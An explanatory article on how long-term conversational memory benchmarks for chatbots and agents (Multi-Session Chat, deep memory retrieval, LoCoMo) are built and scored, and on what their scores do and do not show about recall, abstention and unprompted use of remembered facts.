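# What long-term conversational memory benchmarks measure

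## How conversational memory is tested

Long-term conversational memory is the ability of a chatbot or tool-using agent to use what a person told it in earlier conversations. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. Multi-Session Chat, one of the first, scored how well a model continued a conversation after a break. The later benchmarks LoCoMo and LongMemEval mostly test models with questions about a long conversation history. In 2026, several groups began to test whether a model brings up or acts on an old remark when no question calls for it.

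### Why a language model forgets

A language model writes a reply using its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they hold general knowledge of the world. The context is the text that the software sends with the request. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that every turn of a chat with Claude sends the whole context again. A model that seems to remember the start of a conversation is rereading it. A new conversation starts with an empty transcript, and nothing from the old one reaches the model unless other software adds it to the context.

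A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window, and developers measure it in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for most of its current models, or roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A developer could therefore paste all of a user's past conversations into the prompt. Researchers often test this approach, without any memory software, as a comparison called the full-context baseline. It takes a lot of computation because the model has to process the entire history for each reply, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. A long history can also exceed the window. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes histories of 500 chat sessions, with each history running to about 1.5 million tokens.

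### Write, index, retrieve, read

The alternative is a memory system, software that stores material from past conversations and returns parts of it to the model. For example, on 8 March a user asks an assistant for a stretching routine and mentions that they start training today for a half marathon on 11 October. On 14 June, while asking for help with an email, the same user adds that the organisers announced this morning that the race has moved to 15 November. Dozens of other conversations, about recipes, tax forms and a broken dishwasher, surround these two remarks. On 1 September the user opens a new conversation and asks when the race is.

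The system must save information before the assistant can use it to answer. It might keep each session word for word, cut it into rounds (one user message and one reply), or have a language model extract a short fact such as "running a half marathon on 11 October". The system may fail to save the race at this step. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, relied on strong cues to decide what to save, such as an explicit request to remember something. The runner made no such request. Later versions also go through the chat history in the background and pick up facts the user mentioned in passing.

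Next the system indexes what it wrote by giving each stored piece a key for finding it again. The key is often an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Retrieval begins when the September question arrives. The system turns the question into a query, compares the query with the keys and returns the few passages whose keys are closest. Finally, a language model called the reader receives the question and those passages and writes the answer.

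Wu and colleagues describe the same process in three stages, treating writing as part of indexing. *Agent Memory* (2026) lists seven stages, from ingestion to maintenance. Maintenance matters here because the user has given two dates. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) makes it one of the three parts of a "write-manage-read loop". In Du's account, a well-designed system resolves contradictions and deletes old material as well as adding new. A system without that step would keep both the October and the November date. If retrieval then returned only the March passage, the reader would answer "11 October", and the passage would support that answer.

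A wrong answer can therefore come from any of the steps, and a system can find the right passage and still answer wrongly. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the passages needed for an answer, a poor method of presenting and reading them still lowered its accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. They also compared storing whole sessions with storing single rounds, adding extracted facts to the keys in both cases. With ten retrieved pieces, recall (the share of the needed passages that the search found) was 86% for sessions and 78% for rounds, but GPT-4o answered slightly better from rounds, at 72% against 70%. The right session is easier to find than the right round, but it gives the model much more text to sift through.

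### Items and automatic graders

An item is one scored unit of a benchmark. It consists of a conversation history, a probe and a rule for marking the response. In LongMemEval, the history is a list of dated sessions, and the probe is a question with its own date. The benchmark also supplies a reference answer, or a description of a good answer for open-ended questions. The race history could be used in four different items, each with a question dated 1 September.

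| Ability | Question | Correct response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which event am I training for? | A half marathon | The March remark |
| Temporal reasoning | How many weeks had I been training when I heard that the race had moved? | 14 | Both remarks and the dates of their sessions |
| Knowledge update | When is my race? | 15 November | The June remark, which replaces the March one |
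| Abstention | What finishing time did I say I was aiming for? | The user never gave one | None |

The recall question can be answered from one passage without further reasoning. The temporal question requires subtraction as well as retrieval, because its answer, 14, appears nowhere in the history. The knowledge-update question requires the system to prefer the newest of several conflicting statements, and the abstention question requires it to decline to answer because the history does not contain the information.

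A failure in one of these categories can be scored as a failure in another. Suppose the temporal question were instead how many weeks of training the user will have had by race day. The correct answer is 36. A system that still held the October date would answer 31, and the benchmark would record a failure of temporal reasoning even though the arithmetic was correct and the system had failed to update the date.

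"The 15th of November" and "mid-November, on the 15th" are both right, but a program that looks for an exact string would reject at least one of them. Many benchmarks therefore use a second language model as an automatic grader. It is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and judges whether the response is correct. Wu and colleagues instruct their grader to output only yes or no, and the accuracy score is the share of yeses. Their instructions differ by question type. For temporal questions, the grader accepts an error of one in a count of days, weeks or months, so 13 weeks would pass in the race example. For knowledge updates, it accepts a response that also mentions the old date, provided the response gives the new date as the answer.

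Choices like these affect what a score means. Wu and colleagues checked their grader against human experts on 30 questions per type, using responses from two models, and report agreement above 97%. Agreement was lowest on open-ended questions about preferences and on abstention. This check covered only one grader and one set of responses. Graders elsewhere have made more serious errors, and their answer keys have contained such errors too.

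### What a score is evidence of

Researchers cannot measure a system's long-term memory directly, the way they can measure a person's height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social science term "construct" for such a quantity. Construct validity is the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the construct.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: the phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. For the race item, the phenomenon is memory of what the user said, the task is answering "When is my race?" after a long history, and the metric is the grader's yes or no. The claim might be that the assistant remembers its users. Any of these parts can be weak. The assistant might guess the answer from the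 wording of the question, or the grader might accept a wrong date. Even if the task and metric are sound, the claim might go far beyond what the task tests.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and almost every paper had a weakness in at least one part of the chain. Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, a small shift in the coding would leave about half the papers without evidence that their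 benchmarks are valid. The review stops at 2024, so it doesn't cover the newest memory tests.

Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring the other skills a task requires, so that a failure at subtraction does not count as a failure of memory. They also recommend comparing scores across tests. Scores on two tests of the same construct should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different constructs should be less closely correlated (discriminant validity). Psychologists have run something close to the second check on human memory.

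### Retrospective and prospective memory

All four questions in the table test retrospective memory, the recovery of past content, by asking for that content. Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intention at the right later moment without being prompted. Dismukes (2010), in the review *Remembrance of Things Future*, describes the difficulty as having to "remember to remember", because nobody tells the person when to stop and search their memory.

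Einstein and McDaniel (1990) brought prospective memory into the laboratory in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*. In the procedure that grew out of their work, the experimenter asks participants to do a continuous task, such as rating how pleasant words are, and to press a particular key whenever a certain word, such as "dog", comes up. Dismukes reports that participants fail to press the key on some or many trials, even though they remember the instruction and have little trouble repeating it afterwards.

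In two experiments, Einstein and McDaniel gave younger and older adults a prospective test of this kind and three retrospective tests (short-term memory, free recall and recognition). The older group did worse on the retrospective tests but not on the prospective test, and regression analyses found no reliable relation between the two kinds of score. This gives reason to doubt that a good retrospective score predicts good prospective behaviour, although the two abilities are not wholly separate, since a person who has forgotten an instruction cannot follow it. Two experiments on people cannot establish that language models show the same split, but they are a good reason to test for it.

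In such a test, the runner might write on 20 September that their sister has rented a house in Lisbon from 13 to 16 November, and ask for cheap flights without asking about the race. An assistant that only lists three good fares fulfills the request but lets the runner book a trip over race day. The remark of 14 June should shape the reply, and the flight request is the trigger that makes it relevant.

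The flight request is also a much worse search query than "When is my race?" because it has nothing to do with running. Du notes that an agent's current input is often a poor query, since the passage that would help may not resemble it. Systems that insert their saved notes at the start of every conversation, as Anthropic describes for Claude, avoid this search, but the model must still notice that the dates conflict.

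*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses items like this and pairs them with direct questions about the same dialogues. Comparing the results distinguishes a model that has lost the fact from one that has it but doesn't bring it up. A model can also give unnecessary warnings. If the sister's house were free from 10 to 12 October instead, the assistant should respond with flights and no warning, and objecting because of the old race date would be a false alarm. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) also counts such errors, in a test where agents carry out delayed instructions over a simulated week.

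In the Lisbon case, the user writes first, and the message contains the dates that should trigger the reminder. Suppose instead that an agent had agreed in March to help get the user to the start line, and in August, during unrelated work, it checked without being asked whether the user's hotel booking matched the new date. Dismukes distinguishes prospective memory, which concerns a specific action that someone has put off, from a goal, which is an outcome that a person may pursue by various means over time. The August check would be spontaneous pursuit, meaning that the agent acts toward an aim it took on earlier when nothing in the present input asks for that action. The Lisbon item lacks the conditions needed to test this.

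Existing memory benchmarks differ too much in their items and marking rules for us to assume that all of them score retrieval or that none tests spontaneous pursuit. For each one, we need to ask which of these behaviours its score measures: answering questions about the race, working out or updating its date, admitting that the finishing time is unknown, warning about Lisbon, or making the August check.

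## Multi-Session Chat and deep memory retrieval

Multi-Session Chat is a collection of English conversations that stop and then resume after a break. Facebook AI Research released it in 2021 to train and test chatbots. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2021), Xu, Szlam and Weston scored models mostly on how well they predicted a person's next message, and included no questions about earlier sessions. *MemGPT* (2023), which introduced a memory system of the same name, added such questions to the conversations to create deep memory retrieval, an early question-answering test of chatbot memory.

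### Catching up after a simulated break

Public dialogue datasets in 2021 mostly held conversations of 2 to 15 turns, and leading chatbots such as BlenderBot used at most 128 tokens of context. Xu and colleagues wanted longer conversations, but crowdworkers rarely stay on one job for more than a few minutes, so the researchers built each long conversation from short sessions, up to five in the validation and test sets.

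Crowdworkers play the two characters in each conversation, working from personas, which are short lists of sentences about a character's life and opinions. The first session comes from an older dataset, PersonaChat, in which the characters meet for the first time. For every later session, the researchers drew a random gap of 1 to 7 hours or 1 to 7 days and told the workers to chat "as if you were catching up since last time you two spoke". The gap was imaginary, and a different worker might take over a character from one session to the next. Workers relied mainly on other workers' summaries of the earlier sessions, so models often had to predict messages from people who had just read notes about a conversation rather than people who remembered it.

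A five-session conversation in Multi-Session Chat has about 66 messages on average, and the validation and test sets each contain about 500 of these conversations. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) credits the dataset with pioneering multi-session evaluation, and LoCoMo later drew on the dataset's personas.

### Perplexity

The main score is perplexity, which depends on how much probability a model gives to a text that somebody else wrote. The model reads the context *c* and assigns a probability to each token of the person's actual next message. For a message of *n* tokens, the perplexity is

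$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. According to Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the way a model splits text into tokens directly affects its perplexity. The 2021 figures are useful for comparing versions of one model, but not for comparing that model with today's models.

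Xu and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot on the new conversations and varied what it received from earlier sessions. The table gives its perplexity on the validation set.

| Material from earlier sessions | All of session 5 | Opening of session 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.30 | 10.46 |
| The dialogue | 9.08 | 7.94 |
| Summaries written by a model | 9.00 | 7.81 |
| Summaries written by crowdworkers | 8.96 | 7.77 |

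The crowdworkers' summaries raised the average (geometric mean) probability of a token by about 4% over the whole session, but by about 35% at the opening. Xu and colleagues explain that speakers use an opening message to re-engage the other person, often by drawing on what the two already know about each other. "How is the half marathon training going?" is hard to predict without the history. A few messages later, the topic is in the current session, and a model can follow it without older material.

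Averaging over many tokens makes the effect look even smaller. Suppose the history raises the probability of one token, "marathon", from 1/1000 to 1/4 and leaves every other token at 1/8. The history then lowers perplexity from 13.0 to 7.5 in a 10-token message, but only from 8.4 to 7.9 in a 100-token passage. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, found that fewer than 10% of the tokens in a corpus of government reports depended strongly on distant context. Chat is a different kind of text, but the session-wide scores in the table fit the same pattern.

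The summaries probably worked better than the full dialogue for two reasons. In session 4, the dialogue exceeded this BlenderBot version's 1,024-token input limit for 80% of responses, while the summaries always fitted. The crowdworkers had also referred to summaries when writing their messages, so a model given the same summaries had much the same information as the person it was imitating.

Telling the model how long ago the last session took place made little difference. Perplexity at the opening of session 5 was 7.77 with this note and 7.74 without it. The conversations contain gaps of up to a week, but a model can score well on them with almost no information about elapsed time.

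Much of the improvement also came from learning how crowdworkers talk. On the test set, the original BlenderBot had a perplexity of 12.92 at session openings. Training on Multi-Session Chat lowered it to 8.95, even with the input still cut to 128 tokens, which holds little more than the end of the previous session. Extending the input to 1,024 tokens lowered it to 8.09. Adding retrieval over the old dialogue gave 8.03 to 8.10, depending on the method, and the best system, which retrieved from summaries, reached 7.87. About four-fifths of the total drop therefore came before the model had a longer input or a memory system.

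A model can have low perplexity and still get facts wrong. If the person wrote "Good luck on 15 November", a model that still had the October date would predict one or two tokens badly, but its other predictions would be unaffected. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved an extreme version of this for a broad class of Transformers, the design behind most language models. If such a model can copy arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence correctly and with near certainty, it will copy some other long sequences wrongly with a log-perplexity close to zero. In their experiments, a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one had increasingly similar perplexities as the strings grew, while the probability of copying the second correctly collapsed.

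The score can also penalise a model that remembers well. The runner's assistant might open the September conversation by asking about the broken dishwasher, which would be a reasonable use of the history, but perplexity depends only on the probability the model assigned to the message that the crowdworker wrote.

### Ratings from people

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers talk to the models. Each worker took on a persona, read a summary of four earlier sessions and then chatted with a model for the fifth, in which the model wrote 8 of the 15 messages. The worker marked whether each of the model's messages was engaging and whether it referred to topics from earlier sessions, then rated the whole conversation out of 5.

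The original BlenderBot referred to the other speaker's topics in 14.5% of its messages and received a final rating of 3.14. The trained model with a 1,024-token input reached 22.5% and 3.47. Three systems that stored summaries and retrieved from them reached 26.4% to 33.8%, with ratings from 3.62 to 3.68. Xu and colleagues think these references are probably an important reason people found the memory systems more engaging. However, the system that made the most references did not get the highest rating, and the results don't show how many of the references were accurate.

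Both scores measure how well a model continues a conversation as a person might. Stored history helps with that, but so do general conversational skill and familiarity with the dataset. Multi-Session Chat therefore shows that not all these benchmarks score retrieval. Its human evaluation even counted unprompted mentions of old topics, although a model could get credit for raising any topic at any point.

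### Deep memory retrieval

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) made it much easier to score a model's use of conversation history. The paper's memory system, also called MemGPT, is modeled on how an operating system moves data between main memory and disk, with the context window serving as main memory. As the window fills, the system moves older messages to a database and keeps a running summary in the window. The model can call functions to save facts, search the database and page through the results.

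For deep memory retrieval, the researchers added a sixth session, with one question and one answer, to the five-session conversations. A language model wrote both, and was instructed to ask about something that appeared in the old chat but not in the personas. It was given an example in which two people plan to go surfing and mention a Taco Bell by the beach, and the question asks where they went for lunch that day. The task has a narrow expected answer and effectively prompts the system to search its memory.

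An automatic grader marked 35.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers correct when the model worked from a summary of the five sessions, and 93.4% when it could search the full history through MemGPT. GPT-4's score rose from 32.1% to 92.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved less, from 38.7% to 66.9%.

The baseline was weak because the summary was lossy. A summary tends to drop details like the name of a lunch spot, and a model asked about one can't recover it by reasoning. The instructions also widened the gap, because Packer and colleagues told the baseline models to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information but told MemGPT to make its best guess. They told the grader to be generous and accept a response that touched on the same topic as the reference answer. If the right answer was a shell necklace, a list of souvenirs that included "the necklace" would pass. An admission of not remembering counted as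 wrong. These rules favoured guessing over abstaining, so better memory cannot account for all of the 58-point difference for GPT-4 Turbo.

None of the three models needed a summary. The test conversations have about 60 messages, and Packer and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's context window could hold about 140 messages and GPT-4 Turbo's about 2,600. The MemGPT paper does not report the obvious comparison for this task, which was to include the whole conversation in the prompt.

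### Zep's full-conversation baseline

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison between December 2024 and January 2025 and reported it in *Zep*. They work for the company Zep, which sells a memory system of the same name. The table combines their results with the two GPT-4 Turbo scores from Packer and colleagues.

| What the model could use | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
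| Recursive summary (Packer and colleagues) | 35.3% | not reported |
| Summaries of each session | 78.6% | 88.0% |
| MemGPT's search (Packer and colleagues) | 93.4% | not reported |
| Full conversation | 94.4% | 98.0% |
| Zep's search | 94.8% | 98.2% |

With GPT-4 Turbo, the full-context baseline scored slightly higher than MemGPT. Zep beat that baseline by 0.4 percentage points, or two questions out of 500, and by one question with GPT-4o-mini. The sampling error on a score near 94% is about one percentage point for a test of this size, so the scores of MemGPT, Zep and the full-context baseline are too close to rank. The two groups' summary baselines, however, differed by 43 points. The groups used different versions of GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain some of that gap, but its size suggests that much of MemGPT's original advantage came from the choice of baseline.

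Rasmussen and colleagues also criticised the questions. Every item asks for one fact in one turn, which leaves out more complex uses of memory. Some questions refer to a "weird hobby" or a "favorite drink to relax with", although nobody in the conversation described them that way. Similarly, the Taco Bell question is worded as if the surfing and the meal both happened, but the sample chat contains only a plan to surf and perhaps eat there.

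When Zep announced the results, it concluded that the transcripts were not long or complex enough to properly test contemporary models. Zep had a commercial reason to direct readers to LongMemEval, where its product had a larger lead. The full-conversation result still deserves weight, because it undermines Zep's first place on deep memory retrieval as much as MemGPT's.

Researchers still use the task. *Time is Not a Label* (2026) scores it by the position of the correct fact in a list of search results. One of its measures, mean reciprocal rank, gives 1 if the correct fact comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, then averages over the questions. This measures retrieval directly, because no model has to read the results and write an answer. But the scores can't be compared with the full-context baseline, which pastes in the whole conversation and produces no ranking. A high score therefore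 doesn't show whether a system needs to search such short conversations at all.

### The conversation-opener task

The MemGPT paper includes a second, less-used test on the same conversations. Packer and colleagues had MemGPT write the first message of a new session to see whether an agent would "spontaneously incorporate" what it knew about the user, without a question to indicate which fact to bring up. Xu and colleagues had found history most useful at this point in a conversation.

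The researchers scored each opener by its textual similarity to sentences in the persona and to the human-written opener. On one of the two persona measures, MemGPT scored 0.868 with GPT-4 and 0.830 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, against 0.800 for the human openers. Packer and colleagues say that MemGPT's openers were longer than the human ones and covered more of the persona. A message that includes several personal details may score well on this measure without being a better greeting. GPT-4's openers were less similar to the human openers than GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, at 0.773 against 0.817. The researchers call this a test of engagement, but the scores include no ratings from readers. They also include no model without MemGPT, so they cannot show how much the memory system contributed.

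The task tests unprompted use of facts. If the runner's assistant opened a September conversation with "How is the half marathon training going?", it would have chosen that detail without being asked about the race. But the task required an opening message at that moment, and almost any detail from the persona could raise the score. The agent had not taken on an aim in an earlier session, and no later event made one particular fact important. An agent could earn a high similarity score by asking about training and still fail to check the hotel booking in August.

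MemGPT allows timed events to start the model on a regular schedule, without a message from the user. A test could have used this feature to check whether the agent would return to something it had agreed to do. Both conversational tasks instead called for an immediate response, either an answer or a greeting, so neither tested this.

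## LoCoMo: questions about a finished conversation between two people

LoCoMo is a set of long conversations between pairs of fictional friends, with questions about what each of them said and did. Maharana, Lee and colleagues, from the University of North Carolina, the University of Southern California and Snap, introduced it in 2024. A conversation in the current release has nearly 600 messages, compared with about 60 in a deep memory retrieval conversation. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) calls LoCoMo the standard benchmark for long-term conversational memory, and many developers of memory systems report a score on it.

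### Writing the conversations

Snap Research's project page, *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, says the researchers took short persona descriptions from Multi-Session Chat and had a language model expand them into fuller biographies. A model then wrote a timeline for each speaker, with up to 25 events over several months and links from causes to effects. The runner in the earlier examples might sign up for a half marathon, hurt a knee in training and then start seeing a physiotherapist. Links like these give the friends something to return to in later sessions.

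Two language-model agents played the friends. Each agent had its persona, its timeline and a memory of the earlier sessions. The memory included summaries and short factual statements called observations, for example that a speaker named Melanie had painted a lake sunrise the year before. The agents could also send each other pictures and react to them.

Human annotators then checked the conversations for contradictions between sessions and for departures from the timelines. They edited about 15% of the turns, so a language model wrote most of the text that the benchmark's questions cover. Later descriptions sometimes wrongly attribute the conversations to people. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) calls them human-human, and HiMGA's *LoCoMo 数据集说明*, a dataset guide for users of a memory software project, describes the speakers as real users.

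### Two versions of the dataset

The first preprint described 50 conversations, but the published paper and the public data file have only 10, which the researchers selected partly for their length and partly to make testing commercial models cheaper. The table takes the preprint's figures from *Hindsight is 20/20* and the released file's session and turn counts from *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (Zheng, McKee and colleagues, 2025).

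| | First preprint | Published and released version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 | 10 |
| Average sessions | 19.3 (at most 35) | 27.2 (at most 32) |
| Average turns | 305 | 588 |
| Average length in tokens | about 9,200 | about 16,000 |

The project page still gives the older figures, and some papers from 2025 and 2026 repeat them. For example, *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes a dataset of 50 conversations with about 300 turns each. Length estimates for the same ten conversations also differ. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a widely used memory system, puts the average at 26,000 tokens. EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, the documentation for a testing tool, gives an average prompt of about 94,000 characters, or roughly 23,500 tokens at four characters per token. The prompts include dates and image captions, which may account for part of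 the difference.

The released file has 1,986 questions, but they cover only ten conversations, each between two friends. One conversation accounts for 260 of the questions (13%). If a memory system confuses the two speakers in that conversation, it can get many questions wrong for the same reason. A margin of error that treats the questions as independent will therefore tend to be too small.

### Five kinds of question

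The questions fall into five categories. All the examples below come from the conversation between Melanie and her friend Caroline.

| Category | Questions | What it should require | Example | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | Information from one session | What did Melanie realize after the charity race? | Self-care is important |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Information from several sessions | What activities does Melanie partake in? | Pottery, camping, painting, swimming |
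| Temporal | 321 | Working out a date, order or duration | When did Melanie paint a sunrise? | 2022 |
| Open-domain | 96 | Combining the conversation with general knowledge | What fields would Caroline be likely to pursue in her education? | Psychology, counseling certification |
| Adversarial | 446 | Recognising that the conversation has no answer | What did Caroline realize after her charity race? | None |

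In a session dated 8 May 2023, Melanie says the sunrise painting is from the previous year, so the reader has to work out that the answer is 2022. The question about Caroline's education requires inferring a field of study from her interests.

The adversarial example attributes a fact about Melanie to Caroline. The data file stores "self-care is important" as the trap answer, which a model would give if it found the right passage but overlooked who was speaking. The correct response is to abstain.

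The category labels describe the questions only roughly. "What did Caroline research?" is labelled multi-hop, although the file lists just one turn as its evidence. The file also numbers the categories without naming them, and several groups have guessed the names wrong. *Knowing What is Missing* (2025) matched names to numbers by comparing question counts, and Zheng and colleagues use the same matching. HiMGA's guide and *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) both call the 841 single-hop questions "open-domain". An "open-domain" score may therefore cover either 96 questions that need inference or 841 that are mostly simple lookups, depending on the paper.

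### Scoring by shared words

LoCoMo's original score for answerable questions is F1, which measures how many words a response shares with the reference answer. Precision *P* is the share of the response's words that also appear in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Chhikara and colleagues show the weakness of this measure with the reference "Alice was born in March" and the wrong response "Alice is born in July". Three of the five words match ("Alice", "born" and "in"), so precision and recall are both 3/5 and F1 is 0.60. The correct response "March" would get a lower F1, 0.33, because it contains only one of the reference's five words. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 1/5.

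LoCoMo reduces this problem by using mostly short reference answers and asking for short responses. EvalScope's example prompt requests a short phrase and tells the model to use exact words from the conversation where possible. A system that follows these instructions closely can still get a higher F1 than one that is right more often. On nine of the ten conversations, Zheng and colleagues gave Mem0 an F1 of 32.4 out of 100 and the full-context baseline 21.4. Their automatic grader reversed the order, giving Mem0 37.7% and the baseline 46.7%. Wordier answers from the baseline could explain this, since extra words lower precision without making an answer false.

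Many later papers use automatic graders for this reason. They also report their results as "LoCoMo" scores, but on a different scale from the original, so a grader's 70% is not comparable to an F1 of 70.

### The first results

In the first preprint, from 2024, people scored 87.9 overall and GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.1. The model was limited to 4,096 tokens, less than half of an average conversation in that version of the dataset, so it could not have seen the evidence for many questions. These scores are therefore little evidence of how a current model would do with the whole conversation in its prompt.

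The category scores are another reason to doubt that the 32.1 measures recall. GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.2 on adversarial questions and below 25 in every other category. Adversarial questions make up 22% of the released set, and at that weight they would contribute about 16 points to the average, or half of the overall score. A model that has not seen a passage about a charity race has good reason to decline a question about it, whether or not the question names the right friend.

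Maharana and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo increasing amounts of the conversation. Its overall score rose from 24.1 with 4,000 tokens to 37.8 with 16,000, because it could find more of the answers, but its score on adversarial questions fell from 13.1 to 2.1. The longer input contained more of the true statements that these questions rely on, and the model applied them to the wrong person. The researchers describe these errors as hallucinations.

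Retrieval helped as well, particularly when the system searched the observations about each speaker instead of the raw dialogue. According to Snap Research, the long-context and retrieval methods improved question answering by 22% to 66% but remained 56% below the human score, and 73% below it on temporal questions. People also scored below 100, which is unsurprising because the measure deducts points for wording that differs from the reference answer. Some of the reference answers are also wrong, 6.4% of them according to Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo*.

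### Event summaries and dialogue generation

LoCoMo originally had two further tasks. In event summarization, a model reads the conversation and lists the important events in each speaker's life. Its summary is compared with the timeline the agents used to produce the dialogue, and should include both the events and the causal links between them. For the runner, it would have to connect the knee injury with the visits to a physiotherapist. The model has no question to guide it to a particular passage, so it must decide what matters across the whole history. Snap Research found that long-context models also invented material in this task.

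The other task is multimodal dialogue generation, in which a model continues the conversation with text and images. The researchers tested versions of MiniGPT-5, which can produce both, with and without retrieved observations, and measured how relevant the output was to the original conversation. As in Multi-Session Chat, a model can use an old fact without being asked about it, but a sensible reply that differs from the original scores poorly.

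These two tasks make LoCoMo more than a retrieval test, but later work mostly reports question answering. *AMA* (2026) describes all three tasks but evaluates its memory system only on questions. EvalScope's version leaves out summarization and dialogue generation. Short answers are easier to mark, and a memory system that returns passages can be attached to a question-answering model with little extra work. A high published LoCoMo score is therefore seldom evidence that a system can reconstruct the events of someone's year or take part in a conversation.

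### The missing adversarial questions

Most papers also drop the 446 adversarial questions, leaving 1,540 of the 1,986. Chhikara and colleagues excluded them in 2025 because the category had no reference answers. *AIM* (2026) gives the same reason, and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) says only that it follows "prior work". Public test code has made excluding them a default. *MemForest* (2026) reports that the code for two memory systems, Mem0 and EverMemOS, leaves the category out.

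The lack of a reference answer is a poor reason to exclude these questions. Chhikara and colleagues themselves write that an agent should recognise them as unanswerable, so the correct response is known. LoCoMo's scoring rule doesn't need a reference answer for them, because it gives a point when the model replies that no information is available.

Some of the trouble comes from scoring software that needs a reference answer, which most adversarial questions lack. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, found that 444 of the 446 adversarial questions have an empty answer field. A scoring function in Mem0's code marked every response to such a question wrong, so a correct refusal and an invented answer both received zero. Tanguturi, whose company develops a competing system, concludes that published adversarial scores do not measure refusal. That follows for results from this function, but not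 for results from LoCoMo's original rule or from EvalScope, which does check for refusals. Tanguturi also quotes a co-founder of Mem0 as saying that the benchmark requires evaluation on the first four categories only. However, Snap Research's page lists five categories, and the original experiments scored all of them.

*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* applies a stricter standard for excluding question categories, arguing that "a category is not excludable on the grounds that we lose it". It includes the adversarial questions but mistakes their stored trap answers for correct ones. A system therefore gets credit for saying that Caroline learned the importance of self-care, which is the error the question should catch. HiMGA's guide makes the same mistake.

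*The Sleeping Agent* has a better argument for leaving the adversarial category out of an average. The paper is about compressing old conversations, and a system that has discarded everything can truthfully reply that it has no information. Under LoCoMo's rule, a program that gave this reply to every question would get full marks on the adversarial category and 22% overall without remembering anything. An average that includes the category therefore hides the difference between caution and memory. However, the 1,540-question score, which excludes it, doesn't show the opposite fault of answering every question. Both problems are reasons to report the adversarial score separately, next to the other four.

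Few papers report results on the adversarial questions, but including them can change a system's score considerably. *MemForest* tested Mem0 on these questions with three different language models and found accuracies of 21.3%, 22.4% and 13.9%. A system that answered 80% of the 1,540 ordinary questions correctly and declined to answer 20% of the adversarial ones would score 80% by the usual convention, which excludes the adversarial questions, and 66.5% on the full set.

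*Route to Remember* (2026) compared storing extracted text with training the content of old sessions into a model's weights. The two methods scored 46.4% and 46.9% overall, and every type of memory the paper tested failed on the adversarial questions. Adding a step that checks an answer and regenerates it if necessary raised adversarial accuracy to 73.1%. The resulting system had the best overall score, 60.4%. Its lead came from abstention, so a comparison on the usual four categories would not have shown it.

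Dropping the category also raises the share of single-hop questions from 42% of the full set to 55% of the remaining 1,540, so more than half of a typical LoCoMo score comes from questions that one session can answer. The score doesn't measure abstention, so an assistant could do well on it and still invent a finishing time for the runner who never mentioned one.

### Caroline's plans as answers

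Caroline wants to adopt a child. In the second session, dated 25 May 2023, she is looking into adoption agencies. This is the basis for the question "What did Caroline research?", with the answer "Adoption agencies". Her hope of "creating a family for kids who need one" is also used as a trap in an adversarial question. Although the plan matters a great deal to Caroline, the system under test only has to report it as a fact, as it does with the year of Melanie's sunrise.

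EvalScope's prompt introduces the text as a conversation between two people, Caroline and Melanie, and then requests a short answer. The system takes no part in the conversation, so it has made no promise to Caroline, and nobody has asked it to help with the adoption. In the standard procedure, the questions come after the last session, so the system has no later chance to remind her of an appointment or look for an agency.

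F1 would even penalise a correct answer for adding a reasonable follow-up question. "Adoption agencies" scores 1, but "Adoption agencies. Has she contacted one yet?" scores 0.44 because only two of its seven words match the reference. An automatic grader would probably accept both and give no extra credit for the follow-up.

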